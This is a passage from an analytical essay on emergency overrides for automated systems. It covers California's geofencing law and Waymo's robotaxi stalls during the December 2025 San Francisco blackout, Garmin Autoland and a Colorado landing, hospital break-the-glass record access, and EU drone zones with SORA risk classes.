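Enrolment is the only step in the statute that could help. An official who wants to begin sending messages notifies the manufacturer, which has 30 business days to provide all the information needed to send them. The manufacturer could use this step to issue a password, register a telephone number or set up an online account, but the statute doesn't require any of these. An official from a neighbouring county who arrives to help with a wildfire may also not have enrolled with any manufacturer.

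The manufacturer can call back to check, but that uses up the two minutes. It would probably be better to direct the cars first and check afterwards, because obeying a hoax only keeps them off a few streets until somebody notices, while ignoring a genuine message may let them drive into a fire scene. The exception is a message that covers a large area, such as half a city. A hoax on that scale could strand thousands of passengers or push a whole fleet onto an evacuation route, so a manufacturer might reasonably want stronger proof before obeying.

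Removing the reopening message also limited what an impostor could do. Under the draft, someone impersonating the agency could have reopened a street during a shooting. Under the final rule, every valid message creates or extends a closure, so an impostor could still keep cars out of an area but could not reopen a closed street.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published a few days later, its driverless cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that a plan is safe. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and cars held up traffic while they waited. Waymo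 eventually paused its service, told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

The company was slow to provide figures. On 9 January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that it had given state regulators neither the number of stalled cars nor a timeline. More came out at the March hearing. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA (2026), gives these figures in its summary:

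- More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes.
- In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve a car manually, and first responders handled at least two of these themselves.
- At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

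The first figure probably counts stoppages, not separate cars. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, officials cite Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, and 1,500 separate cars would have been half of Waymo's nationwide fleet, which was about 3,000 cars according to KQED.

There were 1,600 stoppages and 7,000 successful crossings, or about one stoppage for every four or five crossings. The comparison is rough, because the crossings figure covers only Saturday while the disruption lasted into Sunday, and ordinary congestion may have caused some of the stops. But it suggests that long stops were common.

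Officials also struggled to reach Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency director, told the hearing that her staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reports. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. Section 38751 now requires a human operator to answer within 30 seconds.

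### When every car escalates at once

Crossing a dark junction after a full stop was an admissible action, as the first section uses the term, and the cars were designed to do it. They stood still because they escalated the decision to a person. This is sensible when a single car is in doubt, since a person can look at the cameras and answer within seconds. But it depends on requests arriving at different times for different reasons, and a power cut causes hundreds of cars to send requests at the same moment for the same reason.

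A rough model shows how quickly requests for help can overwhelm a fleet's remote operators. In the model, 1,000 robotaxis each reach a junction once a minute. On an ordinary day, a car asks for help at one junction in 500, so the fleet makes two requests a minute. If each request takes two minutes to answer, four operators are enough on average.

Now a third of the junctions go dark, and cars ask for confirmation at one dark junction in five. Each moving car then asks once every 15 minutes, so the fleet makes about 67 requests a minute. KQED gives the number of Waymo's remote operators as 70, and if all of them were on duty and free, they could answer 35 requests a minute. The queue grows until so many cars have stopped that the rest make only 35 requests a minute. If N is the number of cars, T is the time a car drives between requests, and C is the number of requests that the operators can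 answer per minute, then

stopped cars = N − T × C

Here that is 1,000 − 15 × 35, or 475 cars, each of which waits nearly 14 minutes for an answer. All of these numbers except the 70 operators are invented, so the result is not an estimate of what happened in San Francisco. (SFCTA lists the ratio of operators to cars among the details that Waymo declined to give at the hearing.)

In the model, the queue would largely disappear with 140 operators, because they could keep up with the fleet's requests. Halving the share of dark junctions at which cars ask for help would have the same effect without hiring anyone. Waymo seems to rely mainly on reducing requests, although it told the hearing that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days, and was giving the cars information about regional power cuts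 so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

This is a reasonable fix for power cuts. A signal that looks dark to one car might only be hidden behind a lorry, but a report that the whole district has lost power makes it much more likely that the signal is off. The report has to be recent, because power comes back street by street. The fix doesn't help with other events that could confuse a whole fleet at once, such as an earthquake or heavy smoke. For those, the operators need spare capacity or the cars need a fallback they can use without contacting anyone.

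Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* focuses on that fallback. Smith has argued for several years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 system can reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 system depends on a person who is ready to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that waits for an answer by pausing in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not.

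He also noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. The model above leaves out this blocking, which makes delays worse. Answering the second car in a line doesn't help until the first one moves, so operators who take requests in order of arrival waste some of their capacity. Smith suggests, as speculation, that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could lengthen delays well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Waymo later told the hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems, but that doesn't establish that queueing was the problem in December.

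California's new rules require a manufacturer to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many remote assistants it needs, but the section on remote assistants sets no minimum number and no maximum wait for a car. The marked-up draft in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) contains wording that called for manufacturers to give the response time, number and location of the staff who deal with stopped cars. The adopted version of that sentence covers only their roles and responsibilities. A firefighter who calls has a right to an answer within 30 seconds, but a car blocking the firefighter can wait much longer for a remote assistant.

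A geofencing message would probably not have cleared the streets on 20 December. Within two minutes, Waymo could have directed its fleet to leave the part of the city without power, but a car that needed permission to cross a junction would still have had to wait for it. The law might have helped more if officials had used it before the queue formed and for a few streets around the substation.

### Ambulances on the way to a scene

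On 1 March 2026, the day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, according to KQED. California's law doesn't apply there, and even in California it is unclear whether a geofencing message would have prevented a similar incident. An official draws a closure around the scene, but an ambulance can meet a robotaxi anywhere on the way. In the first few minutes, nobody may be free to send a message, and once one is sent, the manufacturer has two minutes to act on it.

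Cars also need to recognise sirens and flashing lights for themselves. The April 2024 version of the bill would have required an outside body to check whether each model responds to them. The Assembly committee's analysis called this an unnecessary burden because manufacturers already certify that their cars can follow all traffic rules. Section 38751 does not require this check. The same analysis lists two incidents in San Francisco in 2023 involving Cruise, a Waymo rival that later lost its driverless permits. In June, a Cruise car stopped in the middle of a road and blocked emergency vehicles on their way to a mass shooting. In August, another collided with a fire engine that had its emergency lights on.

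### Command or safety record

City officials want the power to clear an area of driverless cars because they cannot negotiate with a fleet operator during a fire. Carroll and others complained at the hearing that stalled cars turn first responders into "default roadside assistance". The fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect their existing "avoid the area" notices directly to its software. Waymo's representative said he could not commit to this in the meeting, but that the company was willing to discuss it.

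Waymo told the hearing that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. Its blog post says that it has trained more than 25,000 first responders in how to deal with the cars. Waymo also apologised and accepted responsibility for the failures in communication.

The 88 per cent is the company's own figure. Even if it is right, it doesn't address the officials' complaint, which was about obstruction. The figure measures crashes, so it would not include a car delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes. The crash record would be a good argument against closures so large and frequent that many passengers switched to human drivers, but it is a weak argument against closing a few blocks for an hour.

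The officials' power may be weaker than it looks, because it depends on the state's enforcement. The statute bars the DMV from renewing or expanding a permit unless the manufacturer certifies that it meets the requirements for the telephone line, the voice link and the override. That condition doesn't cover the duty to respond to geofencing messages. The Assembly committee also noted that permits for commercial service never expire, so a condition on renewal puts little pressure on a company that isn't trying to expand. The DMV's newer powers to restrict or suspend permits are a more credible threat.

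Federal law could override some of the remaining provisions. The committee warned that all of the bill's safety provisions might conflict with the federal government's authority over vehicle standards. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, raises the same doubt about requirements for equipment such as the two-way voice link. It discusses geofencing separately, as a rule of the road, and I would be surprised if courts treated geofencing and equipment requirements alike.

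Closing a street to traffic is a more traditional state power than specifying what a car must contain, so the geofencing duty seems less vulnerable to that challenge.

The law also doesn't specify whether a person or a program receives the message. A manufacturer could comply by having an employee read each message and type in the closure, as long as this takes less than two minutes. During a citywide emergency, that employee would face the same kind of surge that kept a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. The kind of direct connection the fire department asked for would avoid the queue, but the software would have to authenticate the sender without a person's help.

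## Automatic landing and hospital overrides: emergencies that widen permission

In aircraft and hospitals, an emergency can permit something that the rules otherwise forbid, whereas a closure in California takes permissions away from a driverless car. Garmin Autoland flies a light aircraft to a runway and lands it without a pilot's help, and pilots may use it only in an emergency. Many hospitals let a doctor open the record of a patient she is not treating if she first declares an emergency. In both cases, the software grants permission without being able to check that the emergency is real.

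### What starts Autoland

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, first got the system certified in 2020. More than 2,500 aircraft now carry it, according to Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, with only one recorded activation in a real emergency. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes three ways for it to start in a notice to pilots, the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*:

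- A pilot or passenger presses a button.
- The aircraft flies erratically, the system steadies it, and the pilot then fails to respond.
- The cabin loses pressure, the autopilot makes an emergency descent, and the pilot then fails to respond.

The UK CAA's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists a long period without pilot input as another trigger for Autoland. King Air Magazine (2023) gives the timings for the King Air, a twin-engine turboprop. If nobody touches a Garmin control for 20 minutes, a message appears. A minute later it turns amber and a chime sounds, and after another 30 seconds it turns red and Autoland begins. A pilot could be unconscious for more than 21 minutes before the system takes over, during which an aircraft flying at 250 knots would cover about 90 nautical miles. A shorter limit would help that pilot sooner, but it would also interrupt more pilots who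 are letting the autopilot work.

The limits are much tighter after a loss of pressure. If the aircraft is above 20,000 feet and the cabin pressure drops to what it would be at 12,500 feet, the autopilot turns left and descends to 15,000 feet. Autoland then begins if the crew does nothing for one minute. As a formula, this trigger is

start ⇔ pressure lost ∧ level at 15,000 feet ∧ no crew input for one minute

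Autoland infers incapacitation from a lack of input and doesn't measure whether the pilots are conscious, so it can't distinguish a crew that is unable to act from one that has decided not to.

### Choosing a runway and clearing the way

Autoland searches for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter. It uses only airports with a published satellite-navigation approach, gives preference to those with a control tower, and takes weather, wind and runway length into account. According to the CAA notice, Autoland is unlikely to choose a government airfield or an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. If the satellite signal fails, the aircraft flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns.

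The system sets the transponder to 7700, the emergency code, and broadcasts a Mayday call on the pilot's last frequency and on the emergency frequency. It normally holds its course for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft out of the way. Then it broadcasts the words "pilot incapacitation", the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes until landing. Near the airport it repeats its intentions every 90 seconds. After landing, it brakes to a stop on the runway and announces that the aircraft is disabled there.

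These broadcasts matter because Autoland cannot comply with many of the rules pilots must follow. It doesn't detect other aircraft, obey controllers' instructions or respond to collision warnings, and it may land against the direction of traffic. It avoids prohibited areas but flies through restricted areas and temporary flight restrictions. Authorities may impose temporary restrictions around a wildfire, so Autoland can fly an aircraft into the area of another emergency.

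Autoland's ability to check for closures depends on its software version. According to the FAA notice, which describes the 2020 aircraft, Autoland does not check official notices of closed runways. The CAA says that recent versions can read digital notices and reject airports clearly listed as closed, but that some aircraft still have older software. Even a current version will not abandon a landing and climb away if a vehicle is on the runway.

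A pilot can cancel at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot key on the panel. The CAA says the system waits up to ten seconds after someone presses the activation button, and two minutes after an automatic activation, before it takes control. Garmin made cancelling easy for pilots but not for passengers. Phil Straub, the head of its aviation division, told The Air Current, an aviation news site, that one of the biggest worries was that frantic passengers would interfere. The passengers' touchscreen lets them talk to controllers while keeping their hands away from the disconnect button.

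### The landing in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the account of its operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland then engaged automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed there safely.

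AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that the FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the agency was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board said it was collecting information to decide whether the event qualified for an investigation. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that Garmin called the flight the first use of Autoland "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency". In AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), a Garmin spokeswoman later said that the system had performed as expected and that the company was learning from the event.

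The pilots were probably able to fly. Another pilot heard someone report the loss of pressure over the radio, through what sounded like an oxygen mask. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, both occupants left the aircraft on their own, and fire officials reported that nobody received medical treatment. Buffalo River says reports of incapacitation were incorrect and came only from Autoland's automatic messages. This evidence doesn't establish how clearly the pilots were thinking at 23,000 feet, but the company says they were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned.

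The operator says the crew left Autoland engaged because the aircraft was in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and nobody knew why the pressure had failed. It also cites the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of Garmin's emergency systems. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else on the radio pointed out that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. Meanwhile, the tower controller was treating the King Air as an aircraft without a radio.

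These reasons are plausible, but they come from the pilots' employer, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its analysis. The choice may also have been less stark than the employer suggested, because the crew could presumably have cancelled Autoland, gone back to the ordinary autopilot and used the radio normally.

### Which emergency?

The "emergency only" condition has at least three versions. The flight manual supplement for the King Air B200, which The Air Current quotes, limits Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA told the same publication that a partly incapacitated pilot may use the system, and that pilots may not use it "unless there is an emergency". The software requires a loss of pressure and a minute without input.

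By the operator's account, the Colorado flight met the software's condition for Autoland but not the manual's. The FAA's comments don't settle whether a fit crew may use Autoland in a real emergency. According to King Air Magazine, Garmin designed it for other emergencies too. So the system worked as its engineers intended in a situation the manual doesn't allow.

Garmin could make the software match the manual more closely by having it ask the pilots whether they can fly, and hand back control if they say yes. But a pilot who lacks oxygen can be both confused and confident, and may wrongly say yes. Since a capable pilot can cancel with one press, it seems better for the system to take over too readily than too rarely. The software could at least broadcast "no pilot input" instead of "pilot incapacitation", because it has established only the first. The difference matters to people on the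 ground, whom the CAA tells to assume a medical emergency on board.

There is a good reason for the manual's limit. Straub told The Air Current that Garmin could certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system because a flight without a working pilot is likely to end badly anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Autoland crashes once in 1,000 landings and a fit crew would crash once in 10,000 of the same landings. If nobody on board can fly, Autoland saves 999 out of 1,000 flights that would otherwise probably crash. If the crew is fit, handing over to Autoland makes a crash ten times as likely. Ice, cloud and an unexplained fault raise the crew's risk, perhaps enough to make Autoland the safer choice, but the crew has only a few minutes to judge that and doesn't know how reliable the system is.

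They may not have known its limits either. The flight manual supplement does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing, according to The Air Current, although the CAA's notice had listed this limit 14 months earlier. A pilot who plans to supervise the system and step in if necessary needs to know that. Garmin designed Autoland to work for a crew that could do nothing, so it had put less thought into what a conscious pilot would want.

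### The pilot's emergency authority

Buffalo River defended the crew's decision under section 91.3 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, paragraph (b) lets the pilot in command deviate from any rule in Part 91, the general operating rules for aircraft, "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The flight manual is not in Part 91, but section 91.9 requires pilots to comply with the manual's operating limitations, so the exception seems to cover those too.

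Each exception in traffic law overrides a particular rule, but paragraph (b) overrides a whole body of rules without naming any of them, so its drafters did not have to foresee an automatic landing system. Its other words limit the permission, which narrows as the danger recedes. A pilot with an engine fire may descend at once without waiting for a clearance, but the emergency doesn't justify flying past three suitable airports to reach his home base.

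In the Colorado case, if the ordinary autopilot would have brought the aircraft down about as safely, the emergency did not require the crew to use Autoland outside its limits. In the crew's defence, they could not know this at the time. An unexplained loss of pressure might have been the first sign of a wider failure, and cancelling a working system would have added another change to an already confusing situation. That seems a reasonable judgement, but "required" leaves as much room for interpretation as "safe gap" does in the Highway Code.

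The regulation lets a pilot deviate from a rule without asking first, but paragraph (c) requires the pilot to send the FAA a written report if it requests one. The pilot also stays accountable for the result. According to The Air Current, if the landing had gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for using Autoland, whether or not they had the information to supervise it.

### Breaking the glass

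Hospitals use a similar arrangement for medical records. Suppose an unconscious man arrives in an emergency department, and the software blocks the doctor on duty from opening his record because it belongs to a ward where she does not work. She overrides the block by declaring an emergency and typing a reason, and reads that he is allergic to penicillin. The software logs her actions, and someone reviews them later. This override is usually called "break the glass", after the pane people smash to reach a fire alarm.

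The override has the same parts as the exceptions in traffic law, plus a duty:

- h1: not treating the patient ⇒ must not read
- h2: not treating the patient, declares an emergency ⇒ may read
- h3: has read under h2 ⇒ must justify within three days ⊗ must face a disciplinary hearing
- h2 > h1

The duty to justify follows an action that the rules allowed, unlike the duty to return to one's lane after illegally crossing a solid line. The doctor commits a breach only if she fails to justify the action, and then the part after ⊗ ("failing that") applies.

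The software can test whether she declared an emergency, but not whether there was one. If she declared one only because she was curious about a neighbour, h2 still opens the record. A hospital that wants to forbid this needs a further rule against false declarations, which only the reviewer can apply. Fernandez's checker would have to escalate when it cannot tell whether the emergency is real. The override deliberately lets the action go ahead and leaves its admissibility to be judged afterwards. Dean Povey argued for this kind of access control in *Optimistic Security* (1999).

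*How to Securely Break into RBAC* (Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues, 2009) builds the override into role-based access control (RBAC). An access check ordinarily returns either "grant" or "deny". The paper adds a third result, "BTG" (break the glass), which means that the user may override the denial if she accepts the consequences. Users whose role doesn't allow the override still get "deny", so a hospital can offer it to doctors but not to the billing office. The paper describes how a Portuguese hospital introduced BTG for access to genetic information, which the law restricts to a small group of staff.

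In *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, Brucker and Petritsch (2009) allow for several levels of emergency, each with its own, more permissive policy. A hospital could use one level to open a single patient's record and a higher one to open every record on a ward during a major accident. This is closer to the pilot's authority because the permission can grow with the emergency, but somebody has to define the levels in advance.

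### How often hospital staff override

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, examined a month of logs from hospitals in central Norway. About 43 per cent of some 12,000 users had used the override, and they had used it for about 54 per cent of roughly 99,000 patients. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that it was used too often and too widely to count as exceptional.

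They also found the logs infeasible to audit, partly because of their size and partly because the recorded reasons were often standard phrases or uninformative. Even if staff used an override only once for each of those patients, they made more than 53,000 overrides in the month. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 4,400 hours, or a month's full-time work for 27 or 28 people. If the hospitals instead checked one override in a hundred, someone who read ten records out of curiosity would have about a 10 per cent chance of having any of them reviewed. The reviewer would then see a standard phrase and might not investigate further.

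The study covers one region and is twenty years old, so its rates may not match those of a modern hospital. It also doesn't establish that staff were snooping. Røstad and Edsberg saw the logs as a guide to legitimate needs that the ordinary rules should have covered. For example, a nurse who phones patients a week after they go home needs their records every time. If a rule extended her access for 30 days, she wouldn't have to use the override.

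Such rules leave fewer overrides for reviewers to check, but staff no longer have to justify each reading. The override rate is a poor measure of privacy by itself, because a hospital that let everyone read every record would have no overrides. A better test is whether the remaining overrides are few enough for someone to read the reasons, and whether the ordinary rules still exclude people who don't need the record.

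### Refusing care or allowing misuse

The case for keeping the override is that a wrong refusal can kill. If the doctor cannot see the allergy, she may give penicillin to a man who cannot warn her. A wrong permission usually does less harm, but if a colleague reads someone's psychiatric notes, later review can't undo the breach of privacy. Review deters staff, who could lose their jobs, but it has much less effect on an outsider with a stolen password.

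For emergency care, this seems enough to justify allowing the override every time and reviewing it afterwards. The argument is weaker for the planned follow-up call, where the nurse could wait an hour for someone to approve her access. A hospital could therefore keep the instant override for emergency departments and intensive care, and make other staff ask first. But patients sometimes collapse in outpatient clinics, so banning the override completely would be risky even there.

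Aviation regulators can't rely on later review as much as hospitals can, because a report to the FAA doesn't undo a crash. They also have less reason to expect routine use. A hospital override takes a few seconds and nobody else notices, while an unnecessary automatic landing blocks a runway and brings out the fire service. In Colorado, the controller closed the whole airport. This probably helps explain why there has been one activation across 2,500 aircraft, although real emergencies of this kind are also rare.

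Even so, pilots may come to use Autoland more freely. The Air Current compares it with the whole-aircraft parachute that Cirrus introduced in 1998. Some pilots were criticized for using the parachute when they could perhaps have landed by hand, but its use is now normal, and Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives. A similar change would be welcome if Autoland proves reliable for crews who are still able to fly, but one safe landing is not enough evidence of that.

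### Who declares the emergency?

In a hospital, a clinician declares the emergency under her own login. The review depends on this because reviewers need to know whom to ask for a justification. Autoland's button works for anyone, including a child, and records no name. This makes sense because the only person in the cabin with authority may be unconscious, and a pilot who is awake can cancel an activation made by mistake.

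When Autoland starts by itself, nobody has declared an emergency. The software infers one from a pressure reading and a timer. If the inference is wrong, the pilots can correct it, but controllers and other aircraft have already begun to act on the Mayday call. In a case the design had not provided for, the Colorado crew left an inferred emergency in force and later, through their employer, gave a different reason for it. An investigator with only the software's record would find the timer and the pressure reading, but not the decision the pilots say they made.

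Garmin could fill that gap by adding a button for "crew able, Autoland continuing". The button would correct the broadcast, let the pilots choose a radio frequency, and record that a person had taken responsibility for the decision. But it would also encourage fit crews to use a system that regulators approved for crews who cannot fly, so Garmin would probably have to show that Autoland meets a higher reliability standard before adding it.

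## Drones: airspace zones and classes of risk

Outside emergencies, whether a pilot may fly a drone depends mainly on where it will fly and who will be underneath it. European law handles these two conditions separately. National authorities draw zones on a map and set rules for each one. For riskier flights, the operator must also assess the danger to people on the ground and in other aircraft, usually with the specific operations risk assessment (SORA).

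### Who creates a zone, and what it can change

Article 15 of the European Commission's drone regulation lets each member state create geographical zones to protect safety, security, privacy or the environment. Within a zone, the state may prohibit some or all drone flights, attach conditions to them, or require pilots to get authorisation first. It may also set environmental standards, or admit only drones of certain classes or with certain equipment.

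A state can also create a zone that relaxes the open category's limits, if it has done a risk assessment first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2021), gives the example of an area for model aircraft flyers, where drones may fly higher than 120 metres, weigh more than 25 kilograms or leave the pilot's sight without authorisation. EASA also describes zones in which whoever manages the area, such as a park authority or the owner of an industrial site, authorises each flight. A private company can therefore decide who flies over its factory, but only if the state has created such a zone there.

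Member states must publish their zones, including the period of validity, in a common digital format. The Irish Aviation Authority's *UAS Geographical Zones* page offers the country's zones as a GeoJSON file, which stores each area as a list of corner coordinates with properties such as a name or a height limit.

Many drones load this data into a "geo-awareness" function, which the regulation defines as one that detects a potential breach of airspace limits and alerts the pilot. The definition doesn't require the drone to stop at the boundary.

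### One zone and one flight

This simplified record describes an invented zone around a chemical works in Ireland:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Corners (longitude, latitude) | (−8.010, 53.300), (−7.990, 53.300), (−7.990, 53.310), (−8.010, 53.310) |
| Height | from the ground to 90 m above it |
| Rule | pilots need prior authorisation |
| Active hours | Monday to Friday, 07:00 to 17:00 UTC |
| Period of validity | 1 March to 31 October 2026 |
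| Who authorises | the site manager |

The zone applies to a drone at position x and height h at time t if

x is inside the corners ∧ 0 ≤ h ≤ 90 m ∧ t is in the active hours ∧ t is in the period of validity

Suppose a pilot wants to film a bridge at (−8.000, 53.305) from a height of 60 metres, on Thursday 9 July 2026 from 17:50 to 18:10 local time. The position, height and date all fall within the zone. The restriction ends at 17:00 UTC, which is 18:00 in Irish summer time, so it also covers the first ten minutes of the flight. If the pilot mistook 17:00 for local time, she would wrongly conclude that the flight was unrestricted. She needs authorisation for those ten minutes, or she can start ten minutes later.

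She could also fly at 100 metres, above the zone but under the general limit of 120, provided she measures height from the same reference point as the record. If her screen shows height above the take-off point, and she took off from a riverbank 15 metres lower than the works, a reading of 100 means the drone is 85 metres above the works and inside the zone.

Software can make similar mistakes. GeoJSON puts longitude before latitude, so a program that reads them in reverse would put this zone in the Indian Ocean and find no restriction in Ireland.

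### From a drone's size to a risk class

An open-category pilot only has to follow the zones and the category's fixed limits. A flight that breaks one of those limits, for example by going out of the pilot's sight, usually falls into the "specific" category, where the operator must submit a risk assessment and get an authorisation. The standard way to do the assessment is SORA, which comes from JARUS (2024), a group of national aviation authorities. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) adopted version 2.5 of SORA in September 2025, although version 2.0 also remains in force under EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

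After describing the flight, the operator looks up its intrinsic ground risk class, which measures the danger to people below before any precautions. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* reproduces the version 2.5 table, which covers drones up to 40 metres across. These are the columns for the smaller ones:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s |
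|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | outside SORA |

(In a controlled ground area, the operator makes sure that only people involved in the flight are present. A drone of up to 250 grams that flies no faster than 25 m/s is in class 1 everywhere.)

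Outside controlled areas, each class stands for roughly ten times as many people. The reason lies in SORA's safety target, which is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. If an operator loses control of the drone p times per flight hour, ρ people stand on each square metre, and a crash kills everyone within an area A, then the expected number of deaths per flight hour is p × ρ × A. To meet the target, the operator needs

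p < 10⁻⁶ / (ρ × A)

If the critical area A were 10 square metres, an operator flying where there are 50 people per square kilometre could lose control at most once in 500 hours. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, the limit would be once in 50,000 hours. A larger or faster drone has a larger A, which is why the classes also rise from left to right. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) covers how to estimate this area for a particular aircraft.

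The operator can then lower the class with mitigations, such as keeping the drone away from people or softening its impact if it falls. Buildings also protect people inside them, so a drone too light to break through the roof of an ordinary house gets a reduction of one class unless it flies over large crowds in the open. If the final class is above 7, SORA no longer applies and the flight belongs in the "certified" category, which has rules closer to those for crewed aircraft.

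The next step is to assign an air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how likely the drone is to meet another aircraft. The class depends on the drone's height, whether air traffic control manages the airspace, and whether the flight is near an airport or over a town. The operator may lower this class as well, for instance by flying only at quiet times. The remaining collision risk determines how well the drone or its crew must be able to detect and avoid other aircraft.

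The ground and air risk classes together determine a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. The level sets how much evidence the operator must provide on 17 safety objectives, which cover matters such as the drone's design, the crew's training and bad weather. A separate step covers the risk of the drone leaving its planned area, and takes into account any outdoor crowd within a kilometre.

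### The same drone over fields and over a town

One example is a delivery drone two metres across with a top speed of 30 m/s, flying at 100 metres in uncontrolled airspace away from any airport. It has a parachute that the authority accepts as lowering its ground risk class by one.

| | Open country, 30 people per km² | Town, 3,000 people per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic ground risk class | 4 | 6 |
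| Ground risk class with parachute | 3 | 5 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
| SAIL | II | IV |

SORA permits the town flight only with much stronger evidence that the drone will stay under control. Without the parachute, the levels would be III and V.

A better parachute, worth two classes, would lower the ground class over the town to 4, but the SAIL would stay at IV because air class c never gives a lower level. Moving the flight to quieter airspace would not help by itself either, because ground class 5 also gives at least level IV. The operator would have to do both to reach level III. Operators therefore have some reason to check the table before spending money on safety, since a cheaper improvement will sometimes lower the level more than a better one.

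For some simpler flights, operators can skip SORA and declare that they will follow a standard scenario. One such scenario covers flights in a populated area, within the pilot's sight, over ground that the operator controls. The drone must fly slower than 5 m/s, and the operator must keep uninvolved people out of a buffer that grows with height. For a drone of up to 10 kilograms, the buffer must be at least 10 metres wide at a height of 30 metres and 25 metres at a height of 120 metres. A fixed table of distances is much easier to check than a risk assessment, but cruder than the method used by the robot arms in the next section, which continuously recompute the risk from distance.

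An operator with a Norwegian or German authorisation must also get confirmation from another member state's authority before flying there, by sending it a copy of the authorisation and any changes needed for the local airspace, terrain and population. Countries can also switch to a new version of the SORA risk assessment method at different times. Civil Aviation Authority Norway accepted new applications based on SORA 2.0 until the end of March 2026, and its authorisations last two years (*Overgang til SORA 2.5*, 2025). Two operators with the same drone and route could therefore work under different versions of the method into 2028.

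### When the map is out of date

A population map can be wrong because it is old. Suppose the town had 4,800 people per square kilometre at the last census and has grown by 2 per cent a year since. After five years it has about 5,300, which raises the delivery drone's intrinsic class from 6 to 7 and its SAIL from IV to V. An operator whose authorisation is based on the census now has too little evidence for the flight, even though the drone and the route have not changed.

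People's daily movements can cause much larger errors. If 20,000 people attend a festival on a quarter of a square kilometre of farmland, the density rises from 30 to 80,000 people per square kilometre and the intrinsic class rises from 4 to 8. Even a new census would miss this, because it counts people where they live. EASA worked with Eurostat and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on guidelines for the data behind the ground risk class. In *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, Cernan, Denele and Markert call the new version a huge improvement but still want one more fix.

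The regulation sets no maximum age for population figures. It requires operators to re-evaluate their precautions regularly and pilots to check before each flight that the surroundings are compatible with the authorised conditions. For example, a pilot who finds a festival at the flight site must not take off, regardless of the population density stated in the application.

Zone data changes faster, and the rules on it are stricter. Drones in the regulation's classes C1, C2 and C3 may fly in the open category only with an "active and updated" geo-awareness function. If a map update fails on the morning of a flight, the pilot should therefore not fly until it works, even if she has looked up the zones on her phone. The rule sets no time limit, so she could argue that the old data is still up to date if the authority has published nothing since the last successful update, but she would have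 to check with the authority to know that.

Pilots of very light or privately built drones don't need the function, but they must still obtain current zone information before flying. Pilots in the specific category must do the same. Downloading the official file may not be enough. The Irish Aviation Authority marks its file as for reference only and tells pilots to also check the published notices of temporary restrictions before each flight.

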